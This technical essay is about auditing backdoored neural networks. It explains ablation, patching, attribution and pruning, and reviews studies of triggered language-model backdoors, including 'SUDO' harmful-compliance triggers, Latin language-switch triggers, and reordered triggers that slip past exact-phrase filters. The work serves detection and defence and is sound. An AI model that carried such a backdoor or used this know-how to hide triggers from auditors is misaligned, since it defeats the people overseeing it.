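The remedy is to ablate sets of units, but the number of sets grows very quickly with the number of units. The neurons of Llama 3.1 8B form more than 100 billion pairs. An auditor can test every set only after cutting the candidates down to about a dozen.

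Something very like the toy result occurs in a real model. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-2 prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". They identified three connections between components that are very important for this task. Accuracy stayed at 99.8% or higher when they removed any one of these connections, but fell to about 31% when they removed any two, which is worse than guessing between the two names.

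Whether a unit counts as necessary also depends on how far the output is from the threshold. If the constant in the toy network were −5 instead of −3, the triggered run would give *y* = 3, and ablating either *h*<sub>3</sub> or *h*<sub>4</sub> would lower it to −1. Each unit would then be necessary and neither would be sufficient, even though both would compute the same values as before.

### Self-repair

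Ablation can also mislead because the rest of the network reacts to it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 factual prompts. They measured each layer's importance in two ways: how much the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's top answer, and how far that score falls when they replace that output with the same layer's output on a different prompt.

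For most layers and prompts, the fall was smaller than the contribution, even though replacing a layer's output may also disrupt later layers, which would make the fall larger. When McGrath and colleagues removed an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less once that score had dropped. Around the middle of the network, these changes together made up for roughly 70% of the loss. The researchers called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

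It is not clear why a network would learn this. An earlier suggestion was dropout, a training method that encourages backups by randomly disabling parts of a network, but this model was trained without it.

Self-repair is harder to deal with than plain redundancy. Suppose *h*<sub>4</sub> were a backup, ReLU(*b* + *t* − 1 − *h*<sub>3</sub>), which stays at 0 unless *h*<sub>3</sub> fails. The triggered run would give *y* = 1 whether or not *h*<sub>3</sub> was ablated. But with *h*<sub>3</sub> intact, *h*<sub>4</sub> would be 0 both with and without the trigger, so comparing activations would not identify it as a candidate. To find it, the auditor would have to ablate *h*<sub>3</sub> and look for units whose activations change in response. McGrath and colleagues did essentially this with layers.

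Later layers counteract earlier ones even without ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. The average cosine similarity between neighbours was about −0.2, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. The reversal grows with the size of the earlier layer's contribution. A neuron's output vector therefore gives only a first indication of the neuron's effect, because the next layer may remove part of what the neuron adds.

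### What value should replace the activation?

Setting a neuron's activation to 0 to remove its influence can give later layers an input unlike any they have processed before, because the neuron may never otherwise take that value.

Suppose the constant in the toy network were −9, and an extra unit, which is always 2 whatever the input, added 3 × 2 = 6 to the output, so that the network worked exactly as before. Setting the extra unit to 0 would give *y* = −1 in the triggered run, and the behaviour would disappear. The auditor might conclude that this unit controls the backdoor, even though it carries no information about the trigger. Setting the unit to its average value, 2, instead would change nothing.

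*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested a small Qwen3 model that had to choose the right capital city from two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The result also held for rephrased questions and for new ones. These findings meet the usual standards for saying that the neurons helped the model to know capitals, but giving the neurons the values they take on other capital questions hardly changed the answer. Their activations were nearly the same on every question, typically about 2.5 in size and varying by only 0.12, so zeroing them had removed a constant that the model relied on.

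Yavuz's result also shows the limits of comparing a set of neurons with random sets of the same size. The comparison is worth making because removing enough neurons of any kind will damage a model. But the neurons were selected because changing them has a large effect, so it is not surprising that they have a larger effect than random ones. Replacing their values with values from other inputs is a harder test of whether they carry the information in question.

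Replacing neurons' values with their averages can also mislead. If half the inputs in the reference data contain the trigger, *h*<sub>3</sub> and *h*<sub>4</sub> each average 0.5, a value neither unit ever takes. Setting both to 0.5 gives *y* = 1, so the behaviour remains even though the two units that cause it have been removed. Averaging over clean inputs avoids this, as does resampling, which uses the neuron's actual value on some other input. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) defines a component's contribution using a real reference prompt, which rules out both zeros and averages.

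### Patching and steering

In the toy network, copying the triggered value of *h*<sub>3</sub> into the clean run gives *y* = 1, and the behaviour appears without the trigger. So *h*<sub>3</sub> is sufficient but not necessary. Patching *h*<sub>2</sub> has no effect, which rules it out.

Patching requires a run in which the behaviour occurs. Without one, the auditor can only steer. Multiplying an activation by a constant, as Arora and colleagues did, can't switch on a neuron that is at 0, so the auditor has to add a value and decide how large it should be. Adding 0.5 to *h*<sub>3</sub> gives a *y* of −1, while adding 1 gives a *y* of 1. A large enough addition can also produce the behaviour through a unit that the trigger never uses, even one with an output weight of only 0.1 if the auditor raises its activation to 31. Steering therefore shows that a neuron *could* produce the behaviour, and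 it is better evidence when the auditor sets the neuron to a value it actually takes.

Steering often works only with very large values. Patrawala and colleagues think their finding helps explain this, since the next layer may undo part of a small change.

Yavuz's second experiment is a good example of what patching can establish. It follows a demonstration in Cammarata's essay on interpretable neurons, in which Qwen3-32B correctly answered "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*, but answered "Simba" after 18 neurons were removed. Yavuz asked three smaller models who killed the father of the film's main character. To answer, a model has to work out that the main character is Simba and then that Scar killed his father. Yavuz then patched in the activations of 12 neurons from a simpler question, which only asked who the main character was.

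All three models switched to Simba. Patching 12 neurons made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 combinations of model and question, while patching 12 random neurons never did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. Usually, between one and eight neurons were enough, depending on the model and the question. The Lion King question needed four in Qwen3-1.7B and eight in Llama-3.2-1B.

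Patching in activations from an unrelated two-step question removed, in the median case, between 85% and 92% of the model's preference for the right answer. Activations from the matching question had a larger effect, between 1.5 and 2 times the size of the original preference. So perhaps half of the matching question's effect came from disrupting the right answer rather than from supplying "Simba". An auditor could run the same check on a backdoor by patching in activations from prompts that contain a different unusual string.

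### Side effects

The toy units *h*<sub>3</sub> and *h*<sub>4</sub> pass the test for specificity. They are already 0 on every input without the trigger, so ablating them doesn't change the network's output on those inputs. Real neurons are usually less specific. When Gu and colleagues amplified the backdoor neurons in their road-sign network, accuracy on clean signs also fell.

Side effects are worth measuring on closely related tasks as well as on general text. In Yavuz's second experiment, neurons selected for one question shifted the model's preference on that question by more than 150% of its original size, but by only 9% to 18% on the others. The neurons in the capital-city experiment lowered the model's preference on every question by about a quarter, an early sign that their function was general.

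Specificity is probably the hardest of the four claims to establish, because the auditor has to show that something does not happen. A neuron can have a rare but useful function that no input in the test set activates, just as the test set can lack the trigger.

### Attribution

Patching every neuron in a large model, one at a time, takes too long. Kramár and colleagues calculate that a 70-billion-parameter model has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, and each would need its own run. Attribution patching estimates all of the effects at once. Let *a* be a neuron's activation on one input, *a*′ its activation on the other, and *m* a measure of the behaviour. Then

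effect of patching ≈ (*a*′ − *a*) × ∂*m*/∂*a*.

The first factor is how much the activation changes between the inputs, and the second is how sensitive the output is to small changes in that activation. The calculation takes two ordinary runs of the model and one backward pass to compute gradients.

For the toy network, going from the clean run to the triggered one, the estimates are 3 × 0 = 0 for *h*<sub>2</sub> and 1 × 4 = 4 each for *h*<sub>3</sub> and *h*<sub>4</sub>. This corrects the mistake in the ranking by difference. The estimates are exact because *y* is a weighted sum of the activations. To tell whether *h*<sub>3</sub> or *h*<sub>4</sub> can trigger the behaviour alone, the auditor still has to compare 4 with the 3 points that separate the clean output from the threshold.

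The estimate fails when the output does not change linearly with a neuron's activation. Suppose the auditor measures the *probability* of the behaviour, 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*y*</sup>), which is 99.3% in the triggered run. Ablating *h*<sub>3</sub> lowers it to 73.1%, a fall of 26 percentage points. Attribution predicts a fall of only 2.7 points, about a tenth as much, because the curve is almost flat at *y* = 5. This is a problem for backdoors because a reliable one will tend to produce its behaviour with a probability close to 100%.

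Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient over several steps between the two activations. With enough steps, it gives the correct 26 points for *h*<sub>3</sub>. If *h*<sub>3</sub> and *h*<sub>4</sub> move together from their clean to their triggered values, it attributes 47 points to each, and the two add up to the full effect of the trigger. Each step requires an extra pass. Arora and colleagues used ten steps, and then got better results from RelP, which treats the nonlinear parts of the model as fixed multipliers and needs only one pass.

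*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared attribution patching's estimates with real patching on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five most important components, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of true effects. Attribution ranked one of GPT-2's attention heads 27th in importance when it was really seventh. Most of the error came from nonlinear steps after the component, so the shape of a neuron's own activation function is a poor guide to how far to trust its estimate. Correcting for the curvature of the rest of the network helped a great deal for attention heads but improved estimates for neurons' activations by only 2% to 7%. Zhang and Wang take this as a sign that the effects of these activations are already close to linear.

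Kramár and colleagues describe another failure, in which a component raises the output directly but lowers it through later layers. The two effects nearly cancel, so a small error in either can make an important component look irrelevant. They recommend using attribution to draw up a shortlist and then actually patching the candidates. This removes false alarms but cannot recover a neuron left off the shortlist, so they also patch random groups of the remaining components to estimate how much they might have missed. A dormant backup has the same activation in both runs, so the formula would estimate its effect as exactly 0 and miss it.

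### Finding a behaviour and changing it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether locating a behaviour in a model shows auditors where to edit the model to remove it. They used 652 facts that the language model GPT-J could state correctly, such as which country a university is in. To locate a fact, they added noise to the name of its subject until the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored the original activations a few layers at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. Separately, they used an editing method called ROME to replace the fact with a false one, trying a range of layers.

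The effect of restoring activations at a layer was a poor predictor of how well editing that layer worked. At the layer ROME normally edits, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the location of the particular fact raised this to 94.8%. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods, as well as erasing and strengthening facts, and location never added more than about 3 percentage points.

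The toy network suggests why this can happen. The unit *h*<sub>2</sub> played no part in the backdoor, but changing its output weight from 0 to −2 gives *y* = −6 + 4 + 4 − 3 = −1 in the triggered run, so the behaviour disappears. The clean run does not change, because *h*<sub>2</sub> is 0 there. Hase and colleagues similarly suggest that, in GPT-J, information builds up over many layers and an edit in one layer can override what others have stored.

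The experiments used short factual sentences and edited whole layers, so backdoors and single neurons could behave differently. The finding still means that an auditor who has located the neurons behind a behaviour may do better by editing something else, and that removing a behaviour by editing one part of the network doesn't prove the behaviour was located in that part.

### Is there only one answer?

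The question of which neurons control the behaviour may have several equally good answers. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, meaning every part of the network that might do the task alone. They found 85 circuits that did it perfectly. On average, each could be consistently interpreted as a set of logic gates in more than 500 ways.

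When the researchers increased the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of valid explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one valid explanation. The number fell when a network had to learn several tasks at once, which gives some reason to hope that language models are less ambiguous, since they learn a very large number of tasks.

But Chen and colleagues found the same problem in GPT-2. They searched for one circuit that could do the Mary-and-John task, and then for another that shared as few connections with it as possible. Each circuit scored 100% using about 4% of the model's connections, and the two shared only 96 of their combined 2,351 connections. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model has many mechanisms for the task, all active in normal use.

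That conclusion may be too strong. The researchers tested each circuit with every other connection set to zero, which never happens in normal use. When they removed the first circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, even though more than 90% of the second circuit remained. Either the few shared connections are disproportionately important, or the second circuit works well only when the rest of the model is set to zero. The replacement value also affects how well repeated searches agree. With an older search method, they agreed on only 4% of connections when the removed ones were set to zero, and on 29% when the removed ones were given values from other inputs.

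Yavuz's patching experiment, which does not rely on setting neurons to zero, also found alternatives. In 17 of the 28 cases where patching changed the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model only weakly preferred the right answer, but in only 4 of the 13 where the preference was strong. Yavuz chose the line between weak and strong after seeing some of the data, so the exact figures are tentative, but the toy network would lead us to expect this pattern. In that network, either *h*<sub>3</sub> or *h*<sub>4</sub> is enough when the constant is −3, but it takes both when the constant is −5 because the output has to change more.

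Méloux and colleagues point out that several explanations may be acceptable if each lets people predict and control the model. How much this matters to an auditor depends on the purpose of the audit. Finding one sufficient set of neurons demonstrates that a model contains a backdoor, but disabling the backdoor requires breaking every set that could produce the behaviour, including any that become active only after the others are disabled.

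## Where does a triggered behaviour sit in a language model?

Several groups have studied language-model backdoors with known triggers, which let them use every test described so far. They have mostly traced the backdoors to attention heads, whole layers and directions in the residual stream, and have rarely tested single neurons. Their results still help narrow a search for neurons, because they separate three steps: recognising the trigger, carrying the signal through the network, and producing the output.

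### Scoring attention heads

In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put three backdoors into each of two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. In the first, a trigger sentence made the model label world news as sports. In the second, the phrase "Current year: 2024" made it refuse every request with the same stock sentence. In the third, the word "SUDO" made it comply with harmful requests.

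They first trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to tell triggered prompts from clean ones using the residual stream at the prompt's last token. From the first layer onwards, the probes were 90% to 100% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. This is limited evidence, because a language model has to represent all the text it reads, and a probe might do just as well on an unusual phrase that triggers nothing. How well the probes worked on other layers is more informative. A probe from an early layer worked only on nearby layers, while probes from about layer 17 onwards worked on one another's layers. The representation of the trigger apparently changes through the earlier layers and settles at about layer 17.

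To find the heads involved, Yu and colleagues averaged each head's output at the last token over 96 triggered prompts. They then ran the model on clean prompts, replaced one head's output with its average, and measured how much more likely the backdoor's response became. If that response *y*′ has *n* tokens and the clean prompt is *x*, the head's score is

*P*(*y*′ | *x*, with the head replaced)<sup>1/*n*</sup> − *P*(*y*′ | *x*)<sup>1/*n*</sup>.

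The exponent turns the probability of the whole response into an average per token, so that long responses don't all score close to zero. Most heads scored near zero. The largest effect the paper singles out came from a head in layer 30 of Llama-2, which raised the per-token probability of the refusal by about 20 percentage points. That is large for one head, but far too small to set off the backdoor. For example, if the per-token probability of a ten-token refusal rose from 10% to 30%, the probability of the full refusal would rise from one in ten billion to about six in a million.

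Next, they set the 32 highest-scoring of the roughly 1,000 heads in each model to zero. They also summed the average outputs of those 32 heads into a "backdoor vector", which they subtracted from the residual stream on triggered prompts and added on clean ones. The table gives the attack success rates, with the vector applied at whichever layer worked best.

| Model and backdoor | Trigger, no change | Trigger, 32 heads ablated | Trigger, vector subtracted | No trigger, vector added |
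|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, news label | 100% | 10% | 2% | 48% |
| Llama-2, fixed refusal | 100% | 70% | 5% | 66% |
| Llama-2, harmful requests | 76% | 4% | 0.4% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5, news label | 92% | 31% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5, fixed refusal | 100% | 91% | 25% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5, harmful requests | 79% | 54% | 56% | 27% |

The paper's abstract reports that ablating about 3% of heads cuts the attack success rate by more than 90%, but that happened in only two of the six cases, both in Llama-2. With Qwen2.5's fixed refusal, ablating 16 heads left a success rate of 82%, and ablating 32 worked less well.

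The vector is the stronger result. Vectors built from 32 random heads lowered the success rate by at most about 10 points and never raised it above 7% on clean prompts, so the choice of heads mattered. Adding the vector had the most effect in the first few layers, while subtracting it had the most effect around the middle. Neither did much after layer 27, so whatever the vector represents, later layers still have to process it before it affects the output.

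### A refusal in different words

The figures for the fixed refusal depend on what counts as a refusal. Yu and colleagues counted only answers that contained the exact refusal sentence from the training data. *Why Attack Success Rate Gives a False Picture of Backdoor Removal* repeats this part of the experiment on both models. In the repeat, ablating 32 heads in Llama-2 lowered the rate of exact refusals on new prompts to 65%, close to the original 70%. But 58 of the 256 answers contained some version of "We are sorry" instead of "I am sorry". The rate was about 99% when every kind of refusal was counted, so the ablation had changed the wording of some refusals but left the backdoor almost intact.

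The vector had a similar problem. Layer 20 of Llama-2 looked like the best place to subtract it, because doing so brought the attack success rate below 5%. But 69.5% of the answers were then "Sorry. I can not help with that." Subtracting it at layer 11 produced about ten times as many good answers and fewer than half as many refusals, so the attack success rate was a misleading way to choose the layer.

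The post proposes a different measure, based on how often the model gives good answers:

behavioural attack success rate = 1 − (share of good answers after the intervention) / (share of good answers expected without the backdoor).

Subtracting the vector at the best layer for Llama-2 produced good answers on 30.5% of triggered prompts, compared with an expected 65.6%, so the behavioural rate was 54%. The rate for Qwen2.5 was 72%. A language model graded the answers. The author checked 280 of them by hand and disagreed with the model's grade on 24. On review, the model's grade was wrong in 13 of those cases and the author's in 11.

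This measure can be too harsh, because an intervention that removed a backdoor completely but left the model writing gibberish would score 100%, the same as one that did nothing. Refusals and good answers are therefore worth reporting separately, as the post also does. Still, ablating heads made both models worse on ordinary prompts and led them to refuse some harmless requests. In Qwen2.5, this began with only two heads ablated, too few to weaken the backdoor noticeably.

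The repeat covers only the fixed refusal, which a model can easily reword. A news label leaves much less room for rewording. But the criticism also affects how to interpret the heads' scores. Yu and colleagues ranked heads by how much each raised the probability of one exact sentence, which may favour heads that influence the wording of a refusal over heads that make the model refuse.

### A trigger that switches the language

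Three studies of the Gaperon models, from a group at Inria, the French national institute for computing research, use a behaviour that is easier to recognise in any wording, a switch of language. The models were trained mainly on English and French text, with two harmless triggers planted during pretraining. The phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" makes a model continue an English text in French, and another Latin phrase makes it continue in German. The triggers work up to 99% of the time.

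In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) examined models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. They compared each real trigger with ten fake Latin phrases of the same token length. This is a better control than leaving the trigger out, because strange Latin in the prompt could not alone explain any difference they found.

The researchers patched activations from real-trigger runs into fake-trigger runs, one layer and token at a time, and found that information about the trigger came together between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network. They then patched individual heads and listed the ten that did most to make the model continue in the trigger's language. Using prompts without triggers, they also listed the ten heads that matter most for ordinary choice of language, by comparing prompts already in French or German with prompts in English.

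They compared the lists using the Jaccard index, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across models and languages, so the lists shared between three and six of their ten heads. Two random lists would have an expected index below 0.01. The triggers therefore seem to use heads that the model already has for choosing its output language.

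The outputs of the shared heads give some further support. For the head with the greatest overlap, the average output after a trigger had a cosine similarity of 0.13 to 0.80 with its average output in ordinary text in the same language, though 0.13 is a weak resemblance. Similarities between different languages were closer to zero.

Ablation gave good evidence that the trigger needs the shared heads for German, but only weak evidence for French. Removing the shared heads made the models much worse at predicting German than removing random heads did, with or without the trigger. For French, there was no significant difference in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suspect this is because French is close to a default for models that have read so much of it, but redundancy could also explain it.

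### Out of sight in the middle layers

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, followed the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model in more detail. They measured how strongly the model favoured a set of French words over a set of English ones as its next token. Call this preference *D*. They replaced the trigger with random noise, restored one component's activation from the triggered run, and calculated

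recovery = (*D*<sub>restored</sub> − *D*<sub>noise</sub>) / (*D*<sub>triggered</sub> − *D*<sub>noise</sub>).

The median preference was about 5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 with noise. A component that restored it to 3.1 would have a recovery of 4.0/6.4, or about 62%.

The trigger's three words make up nine tokens. In layers 3 to 7, attention heads gather information from these tokens into the last one. No head had a recovery of more than about 3%, and the ten strongest together accounted for only 20% to 25%, so an auditor who tested the heads one at a time could easily dismiss them all. When the researchers shuffled the nine tokens, every head's effect fell to nearly zero, which shows that the effects depend on the order of the tokens and not just on which tokens are present.

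The order of the three words matters much less. Four of the five other orders worked at least 96% of the time, and the fifth, complete reversal, worked 70% of the time. Kulumba and colleagues infer that the heads first assemble each word from its tokens and then add the words together, since the order of addition doesn't change a sum. A defender who searched for the exact phrase would miss most of the versions that work.

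From layer 8 to layer 30, the signal stays in the residual stream at the trigger's last token. To test whether it resembled ordinary French, the researchers trained a probe at each layer on 30 pairs of French and English sentences. The probes correctly identified ordinary French text at every layer. On triggered prompts, however, they classified the activations in the middle layers as English, most clearly from layer 17 to layer 26, and switched to French only at the very end of the network. The signal was still present in the layers classified as English, since overwriting the residual stream at the trigger's last token removed most of the preference for French, whichever layer the researchers chose.

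This last test is more informative in the middle layers than at the end of the network. The model computes its next token from the residual stream at the last position, so overwriting that position at the end of the network would remove any behaviour. After an overwrite in the middle layers, later attention heads could in principle have rebuilt the signal from the earlier trigger tokens. They did not, which suggests that this backdoor has no second route through another token.

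Kulumba and colleagues describe the signal as orthogonal (at right angles) to the model's ordinary representation of French. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that the probes miss the signal. When they tried to measure the angle directly, they found no stable direction for ordinary French in layers 16 to 29, so they had nothing to compare the signal's direction with in those layers. A probe trained on other examples might have found the signal.

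The last MLP layer then turns the signal into a preference for French words, with a recovery of about 62%. An attention layer in the middle of the network had the next-highest recovery, at 22%, but its effect varied so much between prompts that its role is unclear.

The choice of noise affected some of these numbers. In six of ten test cases, random noise made the model write repeated characters, fragments of code and similar text, so the researchers repeated the main measurements with common English words in place of the trigger. The figure for the last MLP layer changed by no more than about 3 points, but restoring the last token at layer 3 gave a recovery of 47% with words, compared with 1% with noise. Recovery was lower with noise because the next few layers received no meaningful input from the other trigger tokens.

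The first two Gaperon studies seem to disagree mostly because they describe different depths of the model. One finds that the trigger uses the model's ordinary language components, and the other finds a signal that ordinary language probes can't detect. Both find that the model assembles the trigger in its early layers. The shared French heads that Lasnier and colleagues name in the 8-billion-parameter model are in layers 27 and 30 of 32, after the layers where the probes fail. The signal can therefore take a form that the probes miss and still reach the components that normally produce French.

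Studies still disagree somewhat about that final stage. Kulumba and colleagues attribute most of the effect to the last MLP layer and do not single out the attention layers that contain the shared heads. The studies used different baselines and measures of French, so the relative importance of the heads and the MLP layer is still unclear.

### Detecting the trigger without controlling the response

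The third study, *LLM Forensics* (2026), trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream and on the outputs of the attention and MLP layers in the Gaperon models. The team looked for features that were active at the end of a triggered prompt but not on two kinds of control text, ordinary pretraining text and English prompts that asked for a translation into French or German. The translation prompts helped to rule out features that merely indicate that another language is coming.

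They scored each feature by F1, which combines precision (the share of the feature's activations that really are on triggers) and recall (the share of triggers that activate it):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A feature with a high F1 was a good *detector*. It counted as a *causal handle* only if removing it stopped the language switch or adding it to a clean prompt caused one.

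At layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, all three kinds of activation had features with a perfect or nearly perfect F1, but only the residual stream had features that could be used to control the behaviour. In the best French run, removing the selected residual features cut the share of triggered prompts that continued in French from 82% to 3%. Adding a single feature made clean prompts continue in French 89% of the time. One attention feature had a perfect F1, but adding it produced French only 1% of the time, and the ablation test in the same run had no effect.

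Removing features from the residual stream lowered the German rate from 92% to zero, but adding them to clean prompts at the same layer produced no German. The team attributes this difference to the training text, less than 1% of which was German. A small change to the residual stream may disrupt a switch to German that is already under way but fail to start one in a model that rarely writes the language.

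These are the best results from many runs with different settings, so a typical autoencoder would do worse. A second type of autoencoder produced equally accurate French detectors, but none gave much control over the language. A failed intervention may therefore be due to the particular features an autoencoder has learned as well as to the model itself.

At the end of the network, the best French feature had a recall of 95% and a precision of 19%, for an F1 of 32%. It mostly promoted common French words. A gradient-based attribution method marked the top features there as causes of the behaviour, but removing them did not reduce the French rate, which went from 71% to 77%. Adding them produced French at most 3% of the time. These features seem to be signs that French has already been selected as the output language.

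An auditor needs to treat the units that do these three jobs differently. Units that recognise the trigger are useful for monitoring, because they are active when it appears and inactive otherwise. Some of them may have no effect on the response, like *h*<sub>2</sub> in the toy network, and others affect it only as a group, like the heads in layers 3 to 7. Units or directions that carry the signal are the best place to switch a backdoor off. Units that produce the output are usually involved in the model's ordinary behaviour too, so removing them risks damaging the model, and they can be active when the trigger is absent.

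An auditor who confuses these jobs can make mistakes. Deleting an excellent detector may leave the backdoor working and remove the auditor's ability to see when it is active. An auditor who starts from the output may find only the ordinary neurons that produce French, and learn nothing about the trigger.

None of the Gaperon studies identifies the individual neurons involved. The last MLP layer is an obvious place to look because it accounts for so much of the effect, but it has thousands of neurons and the researchers patched it as a whole. Individual neurons might still control the behaviour even though no MLP features were found that usefully do so. Those features came from the layers' outputs, and Arora and colleagues got much larger circuits from MLP outputs than from neuron activations.

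### Can a warning sign serve as a switch?

Anthropic's 2024 post *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* is the best-known case of detecting a hidden behaviour from a direction in a model's activations. The researchers asked a sleeper agent generic questions, such as whether it was doing something dangerous, and took the difference between its activations for the answers "yes" and "no" as a direction in the residual stream. The position of a new prompt's activations along that direction indicated whether the model was about to misbehave, before it had written anything. The method needed neither the trigger nor examples of the bad behaviour.

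In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested whether pushing the activations the other way switched the behaviour off. They used 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters, and a direction built from the six questions in Anthropic's post. Pushing along this direction worked no better than pushing along random ones. No single push switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking the models.

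This does not contradict Anthropic's result, because a direction, like a single neuron, can predict a behaviour without causing it. Anthropic's sleeper agents were also different models from these 16, so the probe may have detected something in them that the 16 lack.

The same gap appears outside backdoors. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, told models from four families to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models then called 41% to 89% of the falsehoods of that period true, compared with 3% to 6% normally, and the outputs of truth probes shifted with the answers. But removing the probes' directions reduced the effect by only 0% to 13%. The output of a probe at the answer's position correlated with what the model said at 0.82 to 0.94, but the probe's direction accounted for just 1% to 18% of the effect.

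Steering also relies on a direction having the same meaning at every strength. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one vector that steered a model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly he applied it. He also found pairs of vectors that each steered towards their own task but, when added together, steered towards an unrelated one. Hewitt built these vectors as counterexamples, so they may be unusual, but they show why doubling the strength of a vector that partly works may not make it work fully.

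Steering works against some backdoors. Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues report that steering vectors made about 80% of backdoored responses safe in two related models at once. A follow-up paper, *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (2025), extended the approach to models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The researchers had planted these backdoors themselves. In *Ghost Hunt*, a direction built from the trigger worked better than one built from the generic questions. Success probably depends most on whether the direction comes from the backdoor's own signal.

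A "safe" response may still be poor, as the reworded refusals showed. Harabor and colleagues found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers. Even the French rates in *LLM Forensics* can miss such damage, because a program that checks for French would count incoherent English as a success.

### How much depends on having the trigger?

Harabor and colleagues had in mind people who download "abliterated" models, which someone has altered so that they no longer refuse requests. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, has more than 9,000 with that word in their names. If one of them also had a backdoor, a person who downloaded it wouldn't know the trigger and so couldn't find the direction that worked better.

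The *LLM Forensics* team tested part of this situation by training autoencoders on text from which they had removed the trigger. At layer 15, the autoencoders still had features that could make the model switch to French on clean prompts 91% of the time and to German 93% of the time. But when the team replaced the original activations with the autoencoders' reconstructions, the French trigger worked only 16% of the time and the German trigger never worked. The reconstructions had evidently lost much of the trigger's signal, so the team could not test whether the trigger used those features.

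At layer 26, the reconstructions preserved the triggers. Removing features there lowered the French rate from 75% to 39% and the German rate from 92% to 39%, a substantial effect for dictionaries that had never included the trigger. However, the team still needed triggered prompts to choose the features and measure the result. Without those prompts, an auditor would have a list of features that can make a bilingual model write French, but couldn't tell from the list that the model had a backdoor.

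## How can the neurons be found when the trigger is unknown?

An auditor who has only the suspect model cannot realistically try every possible trigger. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>15</sup> strings of three tokens. Testing them all would take about 32 years at a million tests a second, which is far faster than anyone can run a large language model. Testing all strings of four tokens would take about three million years. The auditor would also have to recognise the behaviour when it appeared, which is hard if it is something like a subtle flaw in a program.

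Guessing more selectively doesn't necessarily help. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, zxsimon describes a puzzle in which the trading firm Jane Street put backdoors into three DeepSeek-V3 models with 671 billion parameters each. Contestants had the full weights and could request activations. zxsimon and a friend first had an automated assistant send the models a diverse set of prompts, but this did not uncover the triggers.

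Finding a string that works is easier than finding the original trigger, because many other strings can also work. Li and colleagues tested fragments of the triggers they had planted. In Llama-2, the trigger "BadMagic" made 35 of 50 harmful requests succeed, compared with 18 for "Magic" and 16 for "gic". "2024" worked almost as well as the full trigger "Current year: 2024", with 27 successes against 33. Fragments did worse in Qwen2.5, where "gic" made only 3 of 50 requests succeed. They do not report how many requests succeeded with no trigger, so some of the weaker results may only show that training had made the models less reliable at refusing. But if even one three-token string in a million worked, an auditor guessing at random would need about a million tests on average.

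When the trigger is unknown, researchers have mostly looked for neurons that are inactive on ordinary data, disturbed neurons and watched the output, or used the model's responses to reconstruct a trigger. All three methods were first used on image classifiers.

### Neurons that stay silent on ordinary data

A neuron that responds only to the trigger is inactive on clean data, so an auditor could remove every neuron that is inactive on such data. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg tried this on three backdoored networks in *Fine-Pruning* (2018). The first recognised faces, and identified anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as the same person. The second recognised spoken digits, and reported the next digit up when the recording contained a certain noise. The third recognised road signs, and its trigger was a Post-it note.

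They ran each network on clean inputs and recorded the average activation of every neuron in the last convolutional layer. Then they removed the neurons one by one, starting with the least active, and stopped once accuracy on clean inputs had dropped by more than 4%. The removals had three phases:

- At first nothing changed, because these neurons responded to neither clean nor triggered inputs.
- Then the attack success rate fell sharply while clean accuracy held steady, because these neurons responded only to the trigger.
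- Finally clean accuracy fell, because these neurons did ordinary work.

By the end, the attack success rate had fallen from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech, and from 98% to 35% for road signs.

The sharp fall came only after Liu and colleagues had removed between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons. Pruning can therefore disable a backdoor without identifying the neurons behind it. On clean data, a neuron that activates only on the trigger looks the same as one that is always inactive, and only someone with the trigger can see when one phase of pruning gives way to the next. An auditor without it has to keep removing neurons until the network's ordinary performance suffers.

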